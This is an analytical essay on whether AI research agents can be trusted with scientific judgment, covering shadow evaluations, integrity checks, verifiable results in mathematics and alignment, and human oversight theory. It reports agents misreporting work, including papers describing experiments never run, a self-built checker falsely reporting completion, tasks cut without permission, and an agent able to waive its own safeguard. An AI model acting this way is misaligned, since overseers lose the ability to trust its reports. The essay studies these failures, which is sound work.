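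That is weak evidence about judgment, because a model got no credit for a sound experiment that the human authors hadn't run, another model decided what counted as a match, and five of the seven hidden findings in the hardest paper concerned a single case study. Still, it suggests that how well a model anticipates the necessary checks can depend more on the project than on which leading model is used.

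### Responding to criticism

Each shadow agent could send its paper for review to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. Their comments included many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. In the personas project, for example, the subagent called the traits "hand-picked" and asked how a fixed list of words could distinguish a verbose answer from one about a different topic.

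The agents made poor use of these reviews. The reviews mixed serious objections with many trivial ones, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents gave both similar weight. When a reviewer attacked the design of an experiment, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat. Caveats make a paper more accurate, but they don't repair a bad experiment, and too many make the paper hard to read. Africa complained that the hedging often hid what the agent had done and found.

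Both agents also gave too much weight to the most favourable reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting their early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though every other reviewer was much less positive. Zhang and colleagues had run this same tool on 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It favoured accepting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so for a typical paper, a favourable review from the tool raises the chance of acceptance to

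(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41.

An increase from 32% to 41% is little reason to stop worrying about several negative reviews.

Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that developers might use the subagents' reviews to train better research agents, since the subagents kept rejecting bad drafts. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The subagents were also too generous, mostly returning a "Weak Reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright. This may have encouraged the agents to treat a few more caveats as enough.

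### Changing course and knowing when to stop

The agents could backtrack on details by rerunning experiments, adding checks and correcting errors. Neither abandoned its general approach and started again, although each could have given the question to a fresh subagent with no information about the failed attempts. The test may have contributed to this, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had found nothing. A negative paper was the natural way to meet that requirement.

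Stopping is partly a question of cost. Continuing makes sense as long as

pV > c,

where p is the chance of a worthwhile improvement, V is its value and c is what the extra time and money could achieve elsewhere. In the shadow evaluations c was almost zero, because the agents had no other use for their credit and had instructions encouraging them to spend it. Finishing early with a paper that their own reviewers rejected was therefore a clear mistake. A real laboratory has other projects to fund, and there an agent that quickly drops a hopeless one may be showing good judgment. The unspent budgets are evidence of poor stopping decisions in this test, but they don't show that the agents would always stop too soon.

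Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of what they can get done in an hour, because they learn from text about people, who work much more slowly. GPT-5.5 had a similar problem on PostTrainBench, where agents train small models within a fixed time. It stopped before its time ran out, so the organisers had to keep telling it to continue.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues had given it the TabPFN question in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same budgets, to find out whether the results depended on one model and one scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work. The agent spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left too little for large experiments on the best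 one or for much work on the writing. It found a real dataset with a natural shift, an improvement on the earlier runs, but the paper still made no new contribution and its experiments were still too small.

A better scaffold might have helped. Eight of the twelve coauthors surveyed beforehand thought it might rescue a failed run, and three more were sure it would. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and the agents lost some memory of their work with each restart. But the agent with fewer restarts made the same kinds of mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold using the logs of their trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done with their experiments.

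The coauthors disagreed about the underlying fault, and the logs fit all of their descriptions. Some saw a lack of creativity, since the agents could not think of a new approach once their first ideas had failed. Others saw bad reasoning, or lock-in, meaning the agents got stuck in an early interpretation and couldn't use evidence against it.

Each fault has a different remedy, so a laboratory needs to know which one it is dealing with. If the problem is lock-in, a person could check the project on the first day, or a fresh copy of the model could restart it without seeing the failed attempts. A restart would do little for an agent that has no better ideas. An agent that misjudges the standard for good research needs a more accurate reviewer, and might then manage the rest on its own. Nobody has yet tested these remedies against one another.

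The shadow evaluations are also very small: two questions, two main runs, two trial runs and the check with GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favourite approach to the question. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his group's own paper, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. These biases could easily turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but they explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 less convincingly, given that the agents' own reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

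The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 since Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The closest evidence for September's models comes from a test with a different design.

### Carrying out a scientist's idea

Lee and colleagues collected 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up papers from ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One idea was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results fail. Because the scientists chose the direction, the agent's choice of question can't explain a weak paper.

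Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions its own paper had to meet. It had no time limit and could search the web. If it stopped with an incomplete submission, Lee and colleagues relaunched it, up to five times. They then checked the submission for integrity (whether the paper matched the code and logs), completeness (whether it included everything required) and sufficiency (whether the work met the scientist's standard).

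None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three checks. Here is how the agents did on the individual items and on the integrity check as a whole:

| Model | Items met on the scientist's conditions (%) | Items met on integrity (%) | Papers passing the full integrity check (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 97.8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9 | 88.7 | 6 |
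| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.9 | 57.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8 | 64.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3 | 54.4 | 0 |

The complete failure is partly due to strict grading, because a single missed item fails a paper. An agent that met each item on a checklist 84% of the time would meet all of them only 3% of the time if there were 20 independent items. When Lee and colleagues required 90% of the items instead, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's standard on 4 of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on 3.

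The test also has no human baseline, because nobody has carried out these projects. Some of the targets may be impossible to meet. In a project on reconstructing functions from measurements, the top mark requires a method that matches the accuracy of two older methods on at least four of five functions, using half as many measurements. If no such method exists, even an agent with excellent judgment would miss the top mark. The scientists expected each idea to be publishable if carried out well, but researchers are often wrong about that.

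The agents' logs are more informative about judgment than the pass rate. Lee and colleagues read 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program and therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete. The agent relied on that report in every later review, so it never detected that four planned experiments were missing.

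In 34 of the runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported this instead of fixing it, much as the shadow agents had done with caveats. In 21, it cut down the task without permission. The line between giving up and stopping sensibly isn't always clear. GPT-5.6 Sol tried hard to improve a method for modelling materials, but the method still missed its target for learning from little data and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. The agent then wrote a paper reporting these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, but many supervisors would accept it as a reasonable place to stop.

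For any given agent, longer runs were no more likely to meet the conditions. But the runs compared were on different projects, and harder projects may take longer, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

### Whether the report is true

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one fault. Lee and colleagues call the failing papers dishonest, but a checklist can't always distinguish deceit from carelessness. A paper fails whether the agent made up the numbers or forgot to update a table after a rerun.

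Either way, the person who receives the report can't rely on it. Delegating judgment therefore requires honest reporting, however skilled the agent is. Nguyen could reject the TabPFN paper's conclusion because the paper accurately described the six statistics behind it. A reader can correct bad reasoning if the reported results are true, but good reasoning only makes a conclusion drawn from false results more convincing. Checking the code and logs instead takes much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

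False reports also do more damage as projects build on one another. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 5% of the papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4) did not match their own files, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code (running Kimi K2.5). If ten projects each rely on the one before and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten reports are sound is about 60% at the 5% rate, but only about 2% at the 31% rate.

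The same study shows that an agent can report its work honestly without being skilled at research. Codex had the fewest false reports, but 41% of its papers relied on experiments that were too small, compared with 26% for Claude Code. Codex often described its work as a pilot study, which was accurate, but the work taught little. A laboratory's choice between the two would have depended on whether it cared more about reliable records or adequate experiments. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates are out of date.

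Lee and colleagues' newer results show a similar separation. Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' conditions than Opus 4.8 but fewer of the integrity items. Claude Fable 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 19 points on the scientists' conditions but by only 2 on integrity. However, the three best agents scored high on both, and Opus 5.5 scored 31 points higher than Opus 5 on integrity. Developers may have begun to train for accurate reporting, or it may have improved along with everything else, and we can't tell which from the scores.

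The agents appeared much more honest in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to make a conclusion look stronger. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, although seven of eleven coauthors had expected them to report results selectively. Subagents misstated or invented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

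Those agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers, with false claims of completed work in nine of them. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made the paper more attractive, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch with the record. The instructions may also have mattered. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was explicitly told to double-check its subagents, and it wrote a script that reproduced every result in the paper. Lee and colleagues also warned their agents that every number had to match the logs, so a warning alone is evidently not enough. The long lists of experiments and files that Lee and colleagues required may have given the agents more opportunities to claim something they hadn't done. There were only two main shadow runs, so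 chance could also explain some of the difference.

The best integrity result, in which GPT-6 Astra passed the full check on 11 of 15 papers, needs the most caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a model may be less likely to detect the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. However, Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists, who read papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It also agreed with 83% of the major weaknesses that the scientists would raise as reviewers and that the checklists covered.

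This comparison began with faults that scientists had found, so an overly harsh judge would also have done well. It is therefore stronger evidence that most papers were bad than that any paper deserved to pass. The scientists also read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has yet checked Astra's 11 passes this way.

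## Verifiability: when results can be checked without trusting the judge

You can check some results without the kind of judge that Lee and colleagues relied on. For example, if an agent claims to have found two factors of a large number, you can multiply them to check, even if you trust neither the agent nor its developer.

A result is more verifiable the more reliably it can be checked and the less work checking takes compared with producing it. Factoring a large number is highly verifiable because finding the factors can take years of computing, while multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. The TabPFN agent's conclusion that a model's internals offer no useful signal is much less verifiable, because checking it would require repeating the original project's search for signals.

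Here is roughly how different kinds of results compare, from most to least verifiable:

| Kind of result | Usual check | Cost of a check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program verifies every step | Very low, once someone has written the proof as code | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Score on a fixed metric | A program scores the result on data the agent hasn't seen | Minutes to days of computing | The agent exploits the scoring, or the metric misses the aim |
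| Laboratory experiment | Another group repeats it | Days to years, plus materials | Chance, or small differences in procedure |
| Interpretation of data | Experts look for other explanations | Hours to weeks of expert time | The experts disagree or share a mistaken assumption |
| Conceptual claim | Others argue about it and try to use it | Often years | Nobody agrees on what would settle it |

The order isn't strict, because repeating a simple chemical test can be cheaper than retraining a large language model to confirm its score. A single paper can also contain several kinds of results, such as a reliable score and a doubtful explanation of it.

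### Why cheap checks can make up for poor judgment

When results take little effort to check, there is a good argument for letting an AI system decide what to try, even if its judgment is poor. It will make many bad attempts, but the laboratory will catch them by checking and can discard them.

Suppose that each attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the check never makes a mistake, a success costs on average

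(g + c) / p.

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and an agent with poor judgment succeeds 1% of the time. With an automatic check that costs one cent, each success costs about $1,000. An agent with better judgment that succeeds 10% of the time lowers this to about $100, saving about $900 per success. If an expert instead has to spend half a day checking each attempt, at a cost of $500, each success costs $51,000 with the first agent and $5,100 with the second, so better judgment saves almost $46,000.

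The check also has to be reliable. If it passes every correct result but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of passed results that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the agent succeeds on 1% of attempts (p) and the check passes 5% of wrong results (f), only 17% of the results that pass are correct. If f is 0.01%, 99% are. The check's error rate therefore has to be far lower than the agent's success rate. More attempts don't help, because they produce more true and false successes in the same proportion. They can even lower the share of passing results that are correct, if the agent sees each verdict and gradually learns which wrong results pass.

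The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond its cost. That is reasonable for a proof attempted on an isolated computer, but not for a drug trial.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Epoch AI used it to build a benchmark from open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026.

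In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A separate program compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. A model therefore gets no credit for proving a similar but easier theorem, or for changing a definition to make the theorem trivial.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models performed on 68 problems. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Its full run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. No mathematician had to read its 66 failed attempts.

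Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more problems. The total cost rose to over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so almost all of the money went to failed attempts.

The extra attempts also show that repetition has limits. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts on the problems outside those five produced no solutions. A model that lacks the necessary idea on one attempt tends to lack it on the others too. If you average the results into a single success rate and treat attempts as independent, you will wrongly expect enough attempts to solve every problem.

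Astra's 3% probably understates its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release.

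Checking proofs without Lean takes a great deal of expert time. First Proof, another test of AI systems in mathematics, uses unpublished problems that its contributors have already solved, and accepts proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom note that thirty expert referees reviewed them, two or three to a proof, and that the organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. Unlike Lean, the referees could also judge novelty and exposition.

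### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

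OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (Zvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

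Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only errors that someone has found. If OpenAI's screening had wrongly let through 1% of the roughly 3,600 failures, about 36 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be false. Nobody outside the company knows the real figure. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

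Zvi argues that the checking must have been fairly good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. This argument is reasonable for the famous problems, which attract many readers, but weaker for manuscripts that hardly anyone can follow. Infobae mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem of theirs.

Even a Lean proof may not confirm the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the two. It reports that OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate in one step than the code proves, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

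The mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who trusted the paper because of the code, and then used the stronger estimate in new work, would be relying on something no program had checked.

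### Experiments with a fixed score

Many problems have no formal proof to check, but their solutions can be scored. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, writes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. The mathematicians could see from the score that it fell short on the other eight.

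Anthropic tried this approach on a question in AI safety: how can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If the weak teacher scores W, the strong student would score S with ideal training, and the student actually scores A after learning from the teacher, the "performance gap recovered" is

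(A − W) / (S − W).

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student's full ability is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a deliberately vague direction and had access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments within the set problem.

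If the human researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of what the agents spent, so the comparison doesn't show that an hour of an agent's research is worth more than an hour of a person's. This may not matter to a laboratory, because the agents cost only $22 an hour and it can run hundreds of hours of their research in parallel.

A more serious question is how far the gain carries over to new datasets and larger models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics datasets but only 0.47 on new coding datasets, though the coding result was still twice the human one. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97*, Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the winning method to its production model, Claude Sonnet. The test could have missed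 a small effect, so the method may still help large models. But the agents had been raising a score measured on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and that score was a poor guide to the result on a much larger one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their result supports the claim well for problems with a trustworthy score. But people chose the problem and decided that recovering the gap on small models was a useful measure of progress.

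*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents had to propose training methods and data that improved several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability. The paper reports that the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

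Using several measures makes the score harder to exploit. For instance, a model that refuses every request would do very well on a jailbreak test, but its general capability score would collapse. Some loopholes remain, because training against a deception benchmark could teach a model either to be honest or to recognise the benchmark, and its score would improve in both cases. Also, when researchers pick the highest-scoring of many methods, part of its lead is usually luck, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

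### From data analysis to interpretation

Kosmos, an AI system for data-driven science, shows how reliability can fall within a single report. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours before writing a report. Every statement in the report links to the code or paper it is based on.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from reports written by Kosmos. The scientists judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, 82.1% of those based on the literature, and only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. These percentages imply that about 19 of the statements were interpretive, so the last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 77%. The models Kosmos used in 2025 are also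 out of date.

The pattern is still what you would expect if easy checks help a system do good work. When a statistical test crashes or gives an impossible value, Kosmos can detect the problem and rerun the test. But if it mistakes a correlation for a cause, it gets no such warning. To check that claim, a scientist has to know the field well enough to think of another explanation, and perhaps run a new experiment to rule it out.

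The overall accuracy of 79.4% is therefore less useful to a laboratory than the separate figures. The laboratory could spot-check the data analysis by rerunning some of the code, but it would have to check each interpretation, and these often determine what to study next.

### What a passed check leaves open

A check can show that a result is correct without showing that anyone needed it. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that many of the Erdős problems AI systems have solved were obscure and could be solved with simple variations on known techniques. Lean would verify those proofs just as it would verify a proof of a central conjecture. Epoch's benchmark measures progress on important problems only because Bloom first judged which ones were important, and he describes his selection as very personal and subjective.

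A result can also answer a slightly different question from the one people care about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. The physicists reviewing the work later released its Lean code. One critic objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic complains that the physicists mainly assessed whether the code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, the proof is valid but doesn't settle that part of the prize problem, and no proof checker could have detected this.

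Checking that a result is correct doesn't show that it is original either. The key step in one of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American, though a co-author of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is a different skill from inventing one. An earlier set of ten supposed solutions to Erdős problems came mostly from searching the literature, as the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledges in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

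A proof doesn't show how much help the system had or how often it failed. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper in its October release from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A laboratory deciding whether the system can work alone needs this information, though someone who only wants to use a theorem does not.

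### How far verifiable tasks can carry AI progress

AI research includes many verifiable tasks, such as making training faster or raising a benchmark score. Researchers disagree about how much AI progress could come from optimising these tasks alone.

Besides the weak-to-strong project, optimists can cite cases listed by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. Bubeck expects progress in mathematics to extend to other sciences. A long proof requires days of consistent reasoning, and one mistake ruins it, so a model that learns to write such proofs must learn to find and fix its own errors. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics.

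Members of the team behind the shadow evaluations take the other side in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect agents to bring fast progress on narrow tasks such as improving efficiency, but doubt that this will lead to AI systems that improve themselves across the board. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't reach good research decisions by raising a score step by step, because someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when to start over.

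The newsletter supports its view with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose that agents make verifiable work 100 times as fast. If that is half of all the work, research as a whole only doubles in speed. If it is 90%, research becomes about 9 times as fast, and if it is 99%, about 50 times. Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how much research is verifiable and whether that share can grow.

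The range of results that can be checked without trusting the judge can probably grow to some extent. Chen and colleagues could automate work on deception because other researchers had already built benchmarks for it. Cheap experiments can also replace some judgment. Kanke, for example, had an agent attempt all 415 of the experiments that models proposed, so a poor ranking did little harm. A laboratory can't do the same with training runs that cost millions of dollars each, and someone still has to judge what each new benchmark should measure.

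Amdahl's law also treats the remaining work as fixed, while Bubeck expects models to get better at that work too. The TasteVal results support him, but they come from tasks that have scores. In the shadow evaluations, which gave agents no score to raise, the agents' judgment fell well short of their engineering.

As of November 2026, the evidence better supports the sceptics on what current agents can do without a score, and the optimists on how fast agents improve with one. Neither side has shown how much judgment on other tasks improves after training on verifiable ones. Researchers could test this by giving only one of two versions of a model extra training on proofs and scored experiments, then comparing both on the same shadow evaluations.

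## Authority: which decisions are handed over, and what a mistake costs

Most research decisions can't be checked easily and reliably, so a laboratory that lets a model make them has to rely on the model's judgment. The third premise of the argument from general capability is that this judgment is good enough for the authority the model is given. That depends on the decision as much as on the model. If a model picks the better of two experiments 60% of the time, a laboratory can reasonably let it choose an afternoon's pilot study, but would be unwise to let it choose the project that will occupy a team for two years.

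### Kinds of authority

People can give a model more or less say over research, from asking its opinion to letting it decide what counts as a finding:

| What the model does | Example | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | It ranks proposals, and a researcher picks one | Little, if the researcher also judges the proposals independently |
| Chooses within set limits | Anthropic's agents devised their own methods for training a strong model under a weak one, a problem that people had chosen | Wasted computing time |
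| Controls a budget | An agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had $3,000 for six days and spent it in just over two | The money, and the work it could have paid for |
| Sets the agenda | It decides which problems a group will study next year | Months of work, and the problems that nobody studied |
| Accepts results | It decides that a finding is sound enough to publish or build on | Errors in later work that relies on the finding |

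A model that gives advice has no authority in the strict sense, because someone else makes the decision. The other kinds of authority overlap. An agent that controls a budget can end a line of research by not funding it, and one that accepts a negative result can end work on a whole topic, as the TabPFN agent would have done if anyone had acted on its paper.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing scientific work between people and AI, treats authority as specific to each action. A laboratory might let an agent rent computers freely but require a signature before it uses up a rare sample. Under the framework, changing the rules also requires authority. In the shadow evaluations, a helper agent could waive the rule that required 48 hours of exploration, so the agents controlled the main safeguard against rushing their own work.

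### Formal and real authority

The person who has the right to decide doesn't always control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

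In their model, a principal has formal authority and an agent looks for a project. With probability E, the principal learns what every project would yield and picks the best one for her, which is worth B. Otherwise she has only the agent's suggestion. The agent learns the same facts with probability e and suggests its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which is at most 1, measures how well the agent's favourite serves her interests. Her expected payoff is

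EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. If she gave the agent formal authority instead, its favourite would go ahead whenever it was informed, and her own choice would count only when it wasn't:

eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E).

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives

eE(1 − α)B.

For given values of e and E, the right to overrule matters only when both sides are informed and would choose differently. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6. If the principal is informed 80% of the time, formal authority is worth 28.8 to her, and she relies on the agent's suggestion in 18% of cases. If she is informed only 10% of the time, formal authority is worth 3.6, and she relies on the agent's suggestion in 81% of cases. A supervisor who approves everything without looking has an E of 0. She can still overrule any decision, but she never has a reason to, so the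 agent has all the real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, it can still be sensible for an uninformed principal to approve the agent's suggestion unread, because some projects are very bad and guessing is riskier. This depends on their assumption that an agent who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing. Current research agents don't reliably do that. In Lee and colleagues' tests, about half of the submissions described work that the agent had not done. A supervisor who approves such an agent's suggestions unread may end up with one of the very bad projects.

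Models differ from human subordinates in other ways too. People have more incentive to look for good projects if nobody can overrule them, which Aghion and Tirole count as a main benefit of giving up formal authority. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a model, so the case for delegating to one depends mostly on saving people's time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also replaces the economic theory's conflicting interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that an agent may have or develop dispositions that differ from what the principal wants. Misalignment, drift and bad taste would each lower α in the formula.

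Subordinates gain real authority when their superiors have too much to oversee or too little time. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Someone who first looks at an agent's project when the paper arrives is in much the same position. The amount to oversee is also growing. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes realising, on days when everything breaks, that they no longer know what they have been doing.

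People may also accept advice that they have the time and knowledge to question, a tendency known as automation bias. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had formal authority but mostly chose the option their agent was told to favour. The trial measured how much the agents influenced decisions, not how often those decisions were wrong, since the favoured option may sometimes have been a good one. The analysts also weren't choosing research projects. But if people usually approve what a model recommends, they won't catch many of its mistakes.

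*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. The paper cites earlier work in which explanations and confidence scores did not reliably improve how well people and AI performed together. A researcher could instead write down a choice before seeing the model's, which keeps the two judgments independent but saves no time.

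### What a mistake costs

Suppose a group has to choose between two projects, and choosing the better one is worth V more than choosing the worse. An expert picks the better project with probability q, and a model does so with probability a. The expert's time costs C, and running the model costs next to nothing. The expert's choice is then worth qV − C on average and the model's is worth aV, so delegating pays only if

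C > (q − a)V.

TASTE gives a q of 0.77 for human researchers and an a of 0.60 for the best model. If V is 100, delegating is worthwhile only if the expert's time costs more than 17. If the expert needs half a day, which costs $500, the group should let the model choose whenever the better project is worth less than about $2,900 more than the other. Many pilot experiments fall under that limit, but a choice between two training runs that cost millions of dollars is probably far above it.

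The percentages only illustrate the rule, because TASTE measures agreement with experts, not how often anyone picks the better project. Under the assumptions given earlier, correcting for unreliable labels raises the percentages to about 87% and 64%, and the limit from 17 to 23. If a later model picked the better project 75% of the time and the expert still managed 77%, the limit would be 2.

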